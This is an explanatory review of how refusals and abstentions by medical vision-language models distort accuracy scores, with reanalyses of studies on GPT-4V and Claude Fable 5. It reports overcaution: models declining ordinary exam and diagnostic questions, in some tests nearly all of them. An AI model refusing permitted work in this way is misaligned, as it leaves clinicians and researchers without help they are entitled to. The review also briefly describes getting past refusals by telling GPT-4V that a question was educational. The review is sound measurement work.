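# Refusals and abstentions in medical vision-language models, and why accuracy over attempted answers can mislead

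## What counts as a non-answer, and how it enters an accuracy figure

A medical vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text and answers in text. A doctor can give it a chest X-ray and ask whether there is fluid around the left lung. The model replies with a sentence, a word or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Researchers call this task visual question answering. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a review of the field, lists it among the possible uses of such models, along with drafting radiology reports, retrieving images and triage. Most such systems in radiology are still research prototypes, according to *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*.

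Some of the models are medical specialists, such as MedGemma. Its developers tested it on SLAKE and VQA-RAD, two standard sets of questions about radiology images, in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*. Others are general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which accept CT slices as well as ordinary photos.

Evaluators usually summarize results as accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on image questions from Polish specialist exams for doctors and dentists. The best model got 79.0% right, and only GPT-5.6 beat an approximate human reference on the questions where one was available.

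An accuracy percentage is easy to interpret when every question gets an answer, but often some do not. A non-answer is any response that a grader cannot mark right or wrong, whatever its cause. The evaluator must count it as wrong, leave it out, or fill it in somehow, and this choice can move accuracy by 20 points and change which model ranks first.

### Ways of not answering

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked three general-purpose models 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying image, then had another language model assign each reply one of four labels. An evidence-based refusal withholds the answer because the image does not show enough, or because the question contains a false premise or an ambiguous reference. A safety-based refusal treats the request as harmful or disallowed. A generic refusal gives no clear reason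 of either kind. Any other reply is labelled an attempted answer.

It helps to use *refusal*, on its own, for declining because of a rule or a safety concern ("I can't give medical diagnoses"), and *abstention* for withholding an answer because the evidence or the model's confidence is too weak ("this slice doesn't include the kidney"). A filter around the model can also abstain by suppressing answers below a confidence threshold. Usage varies, though, and *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, counts all of these as abstention. The reason for declining also isn't always clear from the reply. With no special instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models that Suresh and colleagues tested, declined 312 of the 900 questions, 92 of them with generic refusals.

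Abstention is sometimes the right response. For *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), researchers masked the skin lesion in 200 test images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model abstained in only 12% of cases, and in the rest it mostly diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When prompted to describe the image before deciding, it abstained in 72%.

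The number of non-answers therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. Suresh and colleagues found the same with smaller changes to the prompt. When they placed an instruction before the question, telling the model to decline if the image held too little evidence, InternVL3-8B's refusal rate rose from 26.6% to 65.4%. Moving the instruction after the question lowered that rate by about 8 percentage points but raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by about 15. None of the three models is medical, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold in radiology, but comparing refusal rates from studies with different prompts could mislead there too.

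Hedged replies are harder to classify as answers or non-answers. Suresh and colleagues count a reply as an attempt if it commits to an answer, even if it also hedges or contains the language of refusal. A separate "mixed" flag marks replies that contain both an answer and refusal language. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) treats hedging similarly in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without images, where a wrong answer counts as wrong even when the model adds that it isn't sure. *Know Your Limits*, by contrast, has a category of partial abstention for replies such as "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be…".

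The rule matters in medical tests because models often flag a problem and answer anyway. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) replaced the image in 60 Italian medical exam questions with a blank placeholder. The model mentioned the blank image in 35 of the 60 but abstained on only four to six. Under the attempt rule, a reply that mentions the missing image and then names a disease counts as an answer, and the grader marks it right or wrong.

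The rule can be hard to apply. In the experiment by Suresh and colleagues, InternVL3-2B gave 299 mixed replies out of 900 after one kind of additional training, but only 145 replies were labeled "attempted answer". At least 154 mixed replies must therefore have been labeled refusals. Counting every mixed reply as an attempt would at least double the model's answer rate, from 16% to 33% or more. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of SimpleQA, similarly reports that graders disagree about whether a reply is an attempt, as well as about whether it is correct.

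Other non-answers don't show the evaluator any decision by the model. Companies run filters that block some requests before they reach the model and some replies before they reach the user. When this happens, the application programming interface (API) through which evaluators use commercial models often returns only a code. According to Google's documentation, a blocked prompt returns no candidate answer. Google Cloud lists one code for text stopped for safety reasons and another for text that reached its length limit, possibly before giving an answer.

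In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave eight biomedical tests, four of them with images, to Claude Fable 5, released by Anthropic in June 2026, and three other models. Fable 5 declined between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions on six of the tests. Of its 305 refusals on one text-only set of specialist exam questions, 266 were empty. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning but were still blocked. The API marked these replies as refusals, but much of what Fable 5 declined across the tests was standard exam material such as physiology and pharmacology. The researchers could not tell from outside which mechanism was responsible for the refusals.

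Rates like these are unusual. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of open-ended medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, two other models less than 0.1%, and Gemini-3-Flash never. However, *HealMed* counted a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly declined and offered nothing of substance, so it is unclear whether an empty reply would count.

Some failures are purely technical. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the records of real patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Some patients had hundreds of CT or MRI slices, but Anthropic's Claude models accepted at most 100 images per request, so they returned a diagnosis for only about 65% of the cases. Unreadable output is a milder technical failure. On RareBench, which asks for a list of possible rare diseases, GPT-5 refused none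 of 1,122 questions, but Okonkwo and colleagues could score only 1,079 of its replies.

When different kinds of non-answer are all scored as zero, a reader can't tell them apart. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, gave zero to 41 blank replies whose causes the records do not fully explain. In a second run, the logs show that content filtering caused all 47 of Fable 5's failures. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a set of puzzles hidden in stories, has separate columns for filtered requests, transport failures, invalid replies and answers. In its results for Claude Fable 5.1, a filter blocked 585 of 600 requests, and the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered. If the rest had counted as zeros, its score over all 600 would have been below 2.4%.

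### Answer rate, attempted accuracy and overall accuracy

Take a test of N items. A model gives a scorable answer to n of them and gets c right. Its answer rate is r = n/N, which the literature on selective prediction calls coverage. Its attempted accuracy is a = c/n. Its overall accuracy is c/N, and because c/N is the product of n/N and c/n,

overall accuracy = r × a.

A non-answer counts as wrong in overall accuracy and is excluded from attempted accuracy. Wei and colleagues report these measures as "overall correct" and "correct given attempted".

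Suppose a test has 1,000 items. Model A answers 600 and gets 480 right. Its attempted accuracy is 480/600, or 80%, and its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 80%, or 48%. Model B answers all 1,000 and gets 700 right, so both its figures are 70%. Model A scores 10 points higher than Model B on attempted accuracy but 22 points lower on overall accuracy.

When does this happen? Let A be the model with the higher attempted accuracy. It falls behind on overall accuracy exactly when r(A) × a(A) is less than r(B) × a(B), which rearranges to

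a(A) / a(B) < r(B) / r(A).

The order of the two models flips when the ratio of A's attempted accuracy to B's is smaller than the ratio of B's answer rate to A's. Here the first ratio is 80/70, or about 1.14, and the second is 1.0/0.6, or about 1.67, so the order flips. If both models answer equally often, the second ratio is 1 and the order can't flip.

Published results supply cases on both sides of the condition. The figures below are partly recomputed.

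| Test | Model | Answer rate | Attempted accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | A | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Invented example | B | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| SimpleQA, general facts (Wei and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.0% | 44.5% | 28.9% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 99.0% | 38.6% | 38.2% |
| PathVQA, tissue slides (Okonkwo and colleagues) | Claude Fable 5 | 57.9% | 29.3% | 17.0% |
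| PathVQA | Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| MedXpertQA MM, specialist exam images (Okonkwo and colleagues) | Claude Fable 5 | 92.0% | 80.2% | 73.8% |
| MedXpertQA MM | GPT-5 | about 100% | 67.2% | 67.2% |

(For GPT-4o on SimpleQA the paper prints 38.0% attempted, but 38.2 correct out of 99.0 attempted gives 38.6. On PathVQA, Fable 5 declined 71 of 171 questions, and its published 29.3% fits 29 right out of 99, so one further reply was probably unreadable.)

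On SimpleQA and PathVQA, which model leads depends on whether refusals are counted as wrong or excluded. On MedXpertQA MM, Fable 5 leads GPT-5 either way, because its accuracy on attempted questions is 1.19 times GPT-5's, while GPT-5's answer rate is only 1.09 times as high. Excluding refusals moves Fable 5 from last of the four models to first on two text-only tests, PubMedQA and MedQA, a set of licensing questions on which its accuracy rises from 79.7% to 96.6%. But it starts second on PathVQA and first on MedXpertQA MM, so the claim by Okonkwo and colleagues that it goes from last to first wherever it refuses often doesn't hold on every test.

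The paper's RareBench result shows how easily a denominator can be misreported. Fable 5 gave six scorable replies to 1,122 questions, and the paper describes its 0.36% accuracy for the top-ranked diagnosis as computed on those six. No number of correct answers out of six gives 0.36%, but four out of 1,122 does, so the figure is an overall accuracy. The attempted accuracy would be four out of six, or 67%. Although both figures are arithmetically correct, neither is good evidence of how well the model diagnoses rare diseases.

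### What the declined items would have added

Treating model A's 80% as a measure of its ability requires an assumption about the 400 items it didn't answer.

Write a₁ for accuracy on the answered items (the same quantity as a) and a₀ for the accuracy the model would have had on the items it declined. Had it answered everything, its accuracy over the full set, f, would have been the average of the two, weighted by how many items fall in each group:

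f = r × a₁ + (1 − r) × a₀.

Subtracting f from a₁ leaves (1 − r) × a₁ − (1 − r) × a₀, so

a₁ − f = (1 − r)(a₁ − a₀).

Under the selection formula, attempted accuracy exceeds full-set ability, f, by the share of items declined multiplied by how much worse the model would have done on those items than on the ones it attempted. If model A, which declined 40% of items, would have got half of them right, then f is 68%, and its attempted accuracy of 80% overstates f by 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. The excess is zero when the model declines nothing or when the declined items are as hard for it as the rest. It is negative when the declined items are easier for it than the rest, which a safety filter may well cause.

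Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, call f the counterfactual score. In their example, two classifiers differ by 10 points in accuracy on the full set but by only about 3 points on attempted items. Each classifier answers 60 of 100 items. The first gets 58 right and would have got 32 of the other 40 right, so its accuracy is 97% on attempted items and 90% on the full set. The second gets 56 right and would have got 24 of the other 40 right, so its accuracy is 93% on attempted items and 80% on the full set.

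We can choose a value for a₀ in an invented example, but we can't observe it in a real test because it depends on the items the model didn't answer. Choe and colleagues treat this as a missing-data problem and work out when statistics can help. If a model has at least some chance of answering every input, an analyst can estimate the missing scores from its answers to similar inputs. If the model always declines a certain kind of input, more data won't help, because the model could be arbitrarily bad at that kind. They suggest that auditors could require vendors to supply systems that have some chance of answering every input.

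An evaluator can also ask again and insist on a guess. *JMed48k* (2026) did this with Japanese licensing questions after removing their images. Asking again doesn't work well when a filter causes the refusal. Okonkwo and colleagues reworded all 1,115 refused RareBench questions in neutral terms, and 1,011 were still refused.

What about assuming that declined items resemble the answered ones? Then a₀ equals a₁, and attempted accuracy is the model's ability. Anyone who quotes attempted accuracy as ability makes this assumption, usually without saying so. It looks doubtful for Fable 5 on MedQA, where 92.3% of the refused questions came from Step 1, the basic-science part of the US licensing exam, against 45.1% of the answered ones. The declined items there may even have been easy. Of the 258 MedQA questions on which Fable 5 earned no credit, 222 of them refusals, the other three models all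 got 215 right. On the text version of MedXpertQA the corresponding share was only 13.0%. So a₀ may be high on one test and low on the next, even for a single model. (And what other models find easy is only indirect evidence about this one.)

A more cautious approach is to assume nothing about a₀. Since a₀ lies between 0 and 1, f must lie between r × a₁ and r × a₁ + (1 − r). For model A, setting a₀ to 0 gives 48%, which is its overall accuracy, and setting it to 1 gives 48% + 40% = 88%. The width of the range always equals the share of items declined. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces this approach to William Cochran, who tried it in 1953 on surveys with missing data and gave it up because the results were so conservative. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits the economist Charles Manski with proposing this kind of analysis in 1989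 for a mathematically simple setting, which later work extended to more complex ones, and defends the approach as the most credible starting point.

Cochran's complaint applies here as well. Model B's 70% falls within model A's range of 48% to 88%, so the test cannot show which model is better. A would need to get more than 55% of its declined items right to overtake B. Fable 5's range on PathVQA is 17% to 59%, which is nearly useless. But the bounds can settle a comparison when a model declines few questions. On MedXpertQA MM, Fable 5 would score between 73.8% and 81.8% if it answered everything, and even the bottom of that range is above GPT-5's 67.2%. Sampling error aside, Fable 5 would score higher than GPT-5 however it answered the 32 questions it refused.

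### Three questions behind one percentage

A hospital manager deciding whether to install a system wants to know how often it will give a right answer. Overall accuracy measures this, and it counts every non-answer against the system, whatever the cause, because the patient is left without a result. Bassett and colleagues instead scored only the diagnoses that each model returned. They reasoned that companies would probably relax the image limits, and that the share of cases affected depends on how many patients in the sample had CT or MRI scans. Counting the missing diagnoses as failures would have cut the Claude models' scores by about a third. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring diagnostic skill, but the resulting score is less useful to a ward that needs a 300-slice scan read under today's limits.

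A radiologist who already has a model's reply needs to know how far to trust it, and attempted accuracy is the relevant figure for that. Model A does better here, giving 120 wrong answers per 1,000 questions while B gives 300. Someone who considers wrong answers worse than missing ones can also subtract points for them, as Wei and colleagues propose. However, A's 80% attempted accuracy holds only for questions like the ones it answered, under a similar prompt. A change in case mix, meaning the proportions of easy and hard or normal and abnormal items, can change that figure even if the model stays the same. Attempted accuracy should therefore be reported with the answer rate, which also shows when the figure is based on very few replies, such as six out of 1,122.

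f describes how able the model is when made to answer, and neither of the usual figures measures it directly. Overall accuracy equals f only if the model would have got every declined item wrong, while attempted accuracy equals f only if the declined items were no harder or easier for it than the others. Choe and colleagues describe a hospital where this matters in practice. It is choosing between outside programs that read scans, and a human radiologist takes over whenever a program abstains. The radiologist will be unable to read some of those scans too, and the hospital would then have to fall back on whatever answer the program would have given. If its candidates were models A and B, it would most need to know A's accuracy on the 400 declined items, and whether that is above or below 55%.

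## GPT-4V on hospital scans and radiology exam questions

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4V, the first version of GPT-4 that could interpret images, and hospital researchers began testing it on scans within weeks. OpenAI has long since replaced the model, so its scores don't show how well current systems perform. But the early studies still show how the treatment of non-answers affects a result. It changes the main figures by two to five points in one study and by more than 20 in another.

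### Emergency scans

*Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis* (Brin, Sorin and colleagues, 2024) used 230 images from a week of emergency-room examinations at Sheba Medical Center in Israel (103 CT, 74 ultrasound and 53 chest X-ray). Just under half were normal. A radiologist and a trainee chose only clear-cut cases that a first-year trainee would typically diagnose. They excluded any case where the original report expressed uncertainty, so when the model didn't answer, ambiguous findings are unlikely to be the reason.

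The prompt asked for the modality (the type of scan), the anatomical region, and the pathology, or "normal" if the image showed none, in a fixed format. It didn't offer "unknown" as an option, but GPT-4V sometimes wrote that in one or all of the fields. At other times it replied that it was unable to interpret medical images. The first kind of reply looks like an abstention and the second like a refusal. Brin and colleagues grouped the two together and excluded them from the analysis, so the percentages they report are attempted accuracies. Readers can calculate overall accuracy from their counts.

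| Task | Right | Answered | Not answered | Attempted accuracy | Overall accuracy (of 230) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | 221 | 221 | 9 | 100% | 96.1% |
| Anatomical region | 189 | 217 | 13 | 87.1% | 82.2% |
| Pathology | 76 | 216 | 14 | 35.2% | 33.0% |

GPT-4V correctly identified the imaging modality in all 221 images for which it named one. Brin and colleagues write in their discussion that it correctly identified all imaging modalities, but this leaves out the images for which it named none.

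Pathology has the most non-answers, but its accuracy drops the least when they count as wrong. This drop equals the share of items declined multiplied by the accuracy on attempted items, so the same share of non-answers lowers accuracy more on a task where the model is usually right. The drop for anatomical region is 5.7% of 87.1%, or about 5 points, while for pathology it is 6.1% of 35.2%, or about 2 points.

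GPT-4V's non-answers were most common on ultrasound, where it named no pathology for 8 of the 74 images (11%), compared with 4 of the 103 CT images and 2 of the 53 X-rays (about 4% each). It also did worst on ultrasound. It correctly named the anatomical region in 60.9% of the 64 ultrasound images it answered, which is 52.7% of all 74.

GPT-4V named no pathology for 5 of the 18 testicular ultrasound images and 3 of the 46 renal ones, based on the accuracies Brin and colleagues report. They give an accuracy for pathology of 7.7% on testicular images and 4.7% on renal images, which in groups of this size must be 1 out of 13 and 2 out of 43. Adding the 10 images of the upper right abdomen gives 66, which matches the number of ultrasound images with an answer. It is unclear why a larger share of the testicular images went unanswered, because the published counts don't separate "unknown" from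 an outright refusal.

The study's conclusion that GPT-4V was unreliable holds despite the missing answers. Even if all 14 missing pathology answers had been correct, the model would have scored only 39.1%. The order of the three modalities would also stay the same whatever the missing answers were, with pathology accuracy of at least 64% for X-rays, between 35% and 39% for CT, and at most 19% for ultrasound.

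Excluding non-answers from the denominator also raises error rates. Brin and colleagues found that GPT-4V reported a pathology that wasn't there in 101 of 216 answered cases, or 46.8%. Out of all 230 images, the rate is 43.9%. To estimate how often the model would raise a false alarm in an emergency room, a reader needs the lower figure, although Brin and colleagues' warning of a rate above 40% holds either way.

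### Exam questions and five prompts

Hayden, Klochko and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of GPT-4 with Vision on Text- and Image-based ACR Diagnostic Radiology*, tested GPT-4V on 386 retired questions, 189 of them with images, from exams that the American College of Radiology (ACR) sets for trainee radiologists. After the researchers removed nine duplicates, GPT-4V got 246 of the remaining 377 questions right (65.3%). It scored 81.5% on the text-only questions (159 of 195) and 47.8% on those with images (87 of 182). The denominators include every unique question, so any non-answers in this main run counted as wrong.

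The researchers also compared five ways of wording the prompt:

- The original prompt told the model that it was taking a radiology board exam and asked it to choose the correct answer to each question.
- The basic prompt asked for the single best answer to a retired board exam question.
- The short instruction asked for only the letter of the best answer, without reasoning.
- The long instruction cast the model as a board-certified radiologist, told it to study any image carefully, and warned that a missing answer would count as incorrect.
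- The chain-of-thought prompt said that the exam was for research purposes and asked the model to think step by step.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4V got 183 of 265 questions right and declined another 120, most of which had images, according to the Radiological Society of North America's 2024 press release *Vision-based ChatGPT Shows Deficits Interpreting Radiologic Images*. The 265 can't include the declined questions, though the release is unclear about this, because the model would then have answered only 145 questions, fewer than it got right.

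Attempted accuracy with the basic prompt was therefore 183/265, or 69.1%. Overall accuracy was between 47.4% and 48.5%, depending on the total number of questions. That total is unclear because 265 and 120 add up to 385, one fewer than the original 386 questions and eight more than the 377 unique ones. The researchers may have put the duplicates back for this comparison.

The basic prompt looks almost 4 points better than the original on attempted accuracy, 69.1% against 65.3%, but it produced 63 fewer right answers, 183 instead of 246. With the basic prompt, the model declined nearly a third of the questions, which a trainee using it to check answers would have noticed immediately.

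RSNA also reports that the short instruction had the lowest accuracy of the five prompts, at 62.6%. The basic prompt's overall accuracy was about 48%, so the short instruction ranks lowest only if the basic prompt's refusals are excluded. At 62.6% accuracy, the model got more questions right with the short instruction than with the basic prompt if it answered more than 292 of them. If it answered all 377, it got 236 right, 53 more than with the basic prompt.

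For the other prompts, the abstract and the press release give only differences on text questions. Chain of thought beat the long instruction by 6.1 points, the basic prompt by 6.8 and the original by 8.9. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the differences from the basic and original prompts were statistically significant. A bar chart in the paper shows the number of answers and correct answers for each prompt. The answer rate under the long instruction would be especially useful, because that prompt told the model how the researchers would score a non-answer.

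Hayden and colleagues found no differences between any of the prompts on image questions, even though the model declined many of those questions under the basic prompt. The comparison probably left out the declined questions. If they had counted as wrong, the basic prompt's lead of about 2 points over the original on text questions (8.9 minus 6.8) would mean roughly 163 right out of 195. Only about 20 of its 183 right answers would then have come from image questions, compared with 87 for the original prompt, and a gap that large would almost certainly have been statistically significant.

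So the researchers probably compared the prompts using only the questions the model answered under both. This is a reasonable way to test whether wording changes how well the model reads an image when it answers, but it can't detect a prompt that makes the model refuse. The abstract doesn't mention refusals, so anyone using it to choose a prompt would conclude that the wording makes no difference for images.

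### How refusals made the exam easier

GPT-4V's accuracy on attempted questions went up when it answered fewer questions because its refusals changed the mix of questions being scored. The model was much better at text questions than at image questions, and most of the questions it declined had images, so the remaining questions were easier on average.

The table shows how large this effect could be if the model were exactly as accurate under the basic prompt as under the original one, with 81.5% right on text questions and 47.8% on image questions. It gives the accuracy that remains after removing the 120 declined questions from the 377 unique questions. Most of the declined questions had images, but the published summaries don't give the exact split, so the table includes three possible splits.

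| Declined image questions | Declined text questions | Expected attempted accuracy | Expected overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 65.5% | 44.7% |
| 90 | 30 | 69.5% | 47.4% |
| 120 | 0 | 73.4% | 50.0% |

If about 90 of the declined questions had images, the change in case mix would account for the whole rise from 65.3% to 69.1%. The model need not have become any better at radiology. If nearly all of them had images, attempted accuracy should have risen further than it did, which would suggest that the model was doing slightly worse on the questions it still answered. Without the actual split there is no way to choose between these readings. (The type of image question matters as well. With the original prompt, GPT-4V got 69% of chest images right but only 2 of 10 in nuclear medicine.)

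The original run also gives a rough value for a₀, the accuracy the model would have had on the questions it declined. If it could have answered 65.3% of all 385 questions correctly, it would have got about 251 right. It got 183, so the other 68 must be among the 120 it declined, and a₀ is about 57%. That is much closer to 69%, its accuracy on the questions it attempted, than to zero, so attempted accuracy is the better measure of ability here, although the model often gave no answer.

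### Wording, clinical context and time

This estimate assumes that GPT-4V stayed the same between the two runs, which may not be true. The study lasted from September 2023 to March 2024, and Klochko told RSNA that the team hadn't seen the model decline questions in their initial exploration. AuntMinnie's *GPT-4V is limited in interpreting radiologic images* quotes the researchers, who took the refusals as a sign of "an internal tightening of the model's safeguards". If they are right, the basic prompt may have drawn more refusals partly because the team ran it later. Rerunning the original prompt alongside the basic one would have helped separate the effect of the prompt from that of a change in the model.

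Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues (2024), in *Revolution or risk?*, offer better evidence that the content of the prompt matters. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they showed GPT-4V 206 images from University Hospital Aachen and asked for the most likely diagnosis. With the image alone, the model refused 89 times (43%). When the prompt also named the type of scan and gave the patient's age, sex and main complaint, it refused 27 times (13%). Changes over time are also a concern in this study, because accuracy fell by up to 30% when the model read 20 of the images again after 30 and 90 days.

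Brin and colleagues accepted refusals as final, but the Aachen team repeated the question and, if that failed, told the model that the question served an educational purpose. The model eventually gave a diagnosis for every image. Counting these forced guesses, it was right on 17 of 206 images (8.3%) without clinical context and 60 of 206 (29.1%) with it. Had the researchers dropped the 89 initial refusals instead, accuracy without context could have been anywhere from 0% to 14.5%, depending on how many of the 17 right diagnoses came after an initial refusal.

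Clinical context can therefore raise a score in two ways, by helping the model find the right diagnosis and by making it more willing to give one. Both effects can be seen in *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*, in which Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4V with PathChat, their own specialist model for tissue images, on 52 multiple-choice questions. They gave GPT-4V up to three attempts at each question and counted a final refusal as wrong, but they also reported results for only the questions it answered.

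| GPT-4V's input | Answered, of 52 | Right | Attempted accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 28 | 13 | 46.4% | 25.0% |
| Image and clinical context | 47 | 33 | 70.2% | 63.5% |

Adding clinical context raised GPT-4V's overall accuracy by 38 percentage points but its accuracy on attempted questions by only 24. The rest of the improvement came from answering more questions. The model also answered different sets of questions in the two conditions, so the 24-point gain doesn't measure better diagnosis alone. (The numbers of right answers and the attempted accuracies are recomputed from the published percentages.)

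Refusals also account for much of PathChat's lead over GPT-4V. With images alone, PathChat got 41 of the 52 questions right and GPT-4V got 13. On the 28 questions that both models answered, PathChat led by 22 to 13. The other 19 questions PathChat got right were ones that GPT-4V had declined three times. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V's safeguards may explain part of the difference, and PathChat still comes out ahead when they leave the refusals out.

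## The NEJM Image Challenge, where GPT-4V declined a quarter of the cases

Lu and colleagues counted GPT-4V's final refusals as wrong on a test of 52 questions. *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics* (Kaczmarczyk, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2024) applied the same rule to 945 cases from the Image Challenge, a weekly online quiz that the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) has run since October 2005. Each case has a medical image, sometimes a short description, and a question with five possible answers. Readers vote on the answer, and by December 2023 they had cast more than 85 million votes, or about 90,000 per case.

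The researchers tested nine general-purpose models: Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, a preview version of GPT-4V, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and four open models. They prompted each model to act as an expert physician and professor and to reply with the letter of an answer. The prompt didn't include an option to decline.

GPT-4V declined anyway in 227 cases, typically by apologizing and saying it couldn't provide medical diagnoses or interpret medical images. It answered the other 718, or 76%. Gemini failed to answer one case, for which Google's API gave only "OTHER" as the reason for blocking it. The remaining seven models answered every case.

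Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, did best with 565 right answers (59.8%). Opus had 559 and Sonnet 556 (58.8%), and the gap between Haiku and Opus could easily be due to chance. All three beat the average reader, who chose the right answer 49.4% of the time. None came close to the readers' majority vote, which was right in 858 cases (90.8%).

### First or fourth

With the declined cases counted as wrong, GPT-4V came fourth, behind the three Claude models. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues chart its score but don't state it in the text. Fourth place means it got at most 555 cases right, and the table shows what different totals up to that limit would imply.

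| Right answers from GPT-4V | Overall accuracy (of 945) | Attempted accuracy (of 718) | Rank by attempted accuracy | Declined cases it would need to get right to overtake Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 422 | 44.7% | 58.8% | Fourth | 144 of 227 (63%) |
| 430 | 45.5% | 59.9% | First | 136 of 227 (60%) |
| 467 | 49.4% | 65.0% | First | 99 of 227 (44%) |
| 555 | 58.7% | 77.3% | First | 11 of 227 (5%) |

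The Claude models are so close together that only eight right answers separate fourth place from first. GPT-4V would have the highest attempted accuracy of all nine models if it got at least 430 cases right (45.5% overall accuracy). It probably did, since *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies, including this one, as showing that models such as GPT-4V can rival or exceed average human performance on these cases. If GPT-4V only matched the average reader, it got 467 right, and its attempted accuracy was 5 points above Haiku's.

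That wouldn't make GPT-4V the better model. To overtake Haiku on all 945 cases, it would still have needed to get 99 of the 227 declined cases right, and random guessing among five options would give it only about 45. Comparing the models on the 718 cases that both answered would help, but it wouldn't explain the 227 that GPT-4V declined.

The human average of 49.4% also leaves out abstentions. It is calculated from votes, so it excludes readers who looked at a case and moved on without answering because they had no idea. That makes it an attempted accuracy, while GPT-4V's published score is an overall accuracy. Nobody knows how many readers skipped a case, but the comparison somewhat disadvantages GPT-4V.

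### Which cases it declined

The cases GPT-4V declined had larger images and shorter questions than those it answered, and readers found them slightly harder. On average, 47.6% of readers chose the right answer in the declined cases, compared with 50.0% in the answered ones.

If the declined cases had been harder for GPT-4V by the same 2.4 points, its refusals would have raised its attempted accuracy by only about 0.6 points. This is the selection formula's product of the share of declined cases and the difference in accuracy (0.24 × 2.4). Allowing for sampling error, the gap between the two groups of cases could plausibly be as large as 4.5 points, but the effect would still be only about 1.1 points.

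However, cases that are hard for readers aren't always hard for models. Zhou and colleagues gave 200 of the quiz's cases to four models from 2025 and divided the cases into three groups by how well readers had done. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen 3 fell from 82.1% on the easiest group to 51.5% on the hardest, but that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell only from 98.5% to 92.4%. Kurz, Merzhevich and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking vision-language models for diagnostics in emergency and critical care settings*, tested GPT-4o and a dozen small open models on 1,012 cases and found relatively minor differences between difficulty levels.

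The length of the question may matter more. Some cases in the quiz ask for the most likely diagnosis and say nothing about the patient, so a model has only the image to go on. Zhou and colleagues measured how much models depend on the text by removing either the text or the image:

| Model | Text and image | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 94% | 92.5% | 91.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 92% | 89% | 54% |
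| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5% | 90% | 65% |
| Qwen 3 | 69% | 77% | 36.5% |

Three of the four models lost far more accuracy without the text than without the image. (Zhou and colleagues warn that o4-mini-high may have scored high on images alone because it had seen the cases in training.) A human specialist may recognize a rash from a photograph without the patient's history, so a short question could be much harder for a model than the readers' votes suggest.

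If GPT-4V would have scored 20 points lower on the declined cases than on the ones it answered, its accuracy over attempted cases would overstate its ability by 4.8 points instead of 0.6. In the scenario with 467 right answers, its accuracy over the full set would then be about 60%, level with Haiku. A gap of 38 points, the amount Claude 4 Opus lost without any text, would raise the overstatement to 9 points and put GPT-4V clearly behind Haiku. That gap is an extreme case, since the declined questions were shorter on average but not blank. Still, a small difference in human difficulty is weak evidence that the refusals did not distort the comparison.

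### Why a model would decline a medical image

Kaczmarczyk and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V may have refused because the images were inappropriate, because photographs of patients raised privacy concerns, or because its training favored giving no answer over giving a wrong one. The reason affects how to interpret the score. A privacy rule might exclude photographs of faces regardless of how easy the diagnosis is, while a model trained to avoid mistakes would tend to decline the cases it was likely to get wrong.

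OpenAI had reasons to be cautious. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that early users were already asking for diagnoses and treatment recommendations before the public release. OpenAI had medically trained testers try the model as both a layperson and a professional would. They found that it could interpret the same medical image correctly one time and wrongly another, even when the question was the same. It could also confuse left and right, because the right side of a scan conventionally shows the patient's left. That mistake could direct treatment to the wrong side of the body. OpenAI concluded that this version of GPT-4V wasn't fit for any medical function or as a substitute for professional advice.

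But the system card doesn't explain how that judgment became a refusal. It lists three kinds of request about images of people that GPT-4V refuses, and medical images aren't on the list. The three are identifying a person, inferring sensitive traits such as age or race, and making "ungrounded inferences", which are conclusions that the image and text don't justify. OpenAI's example of the last is guessing someone's personality type from a photo.

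Perhaps some refusals in the quiz were a side effect of this training. A photograph of a patient with the question "What is the diagnosis?" looks a little like a request for an ungrounded inference, and a longer case description would make it look less like one. This would explain why GPT-4V declined more of the short questions, and why it refused less often when the Aachen team added clinical context. It wouldn't explain why the model also declined CT and ultrasound images in other studies, since no person is recognizable in them. More direct training against giving diagnoses is an equally plausible explanation, and the published evidence isn't enough to decide between the two.

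Kaczmarczyk and colleagues object that the restrictions interfere with scientific evaluation and may not work, since the model still answered most of the clinical questions. They ask developers to explain why a model doesn't respond and propose accounts that would give researchers access to less restricted models.

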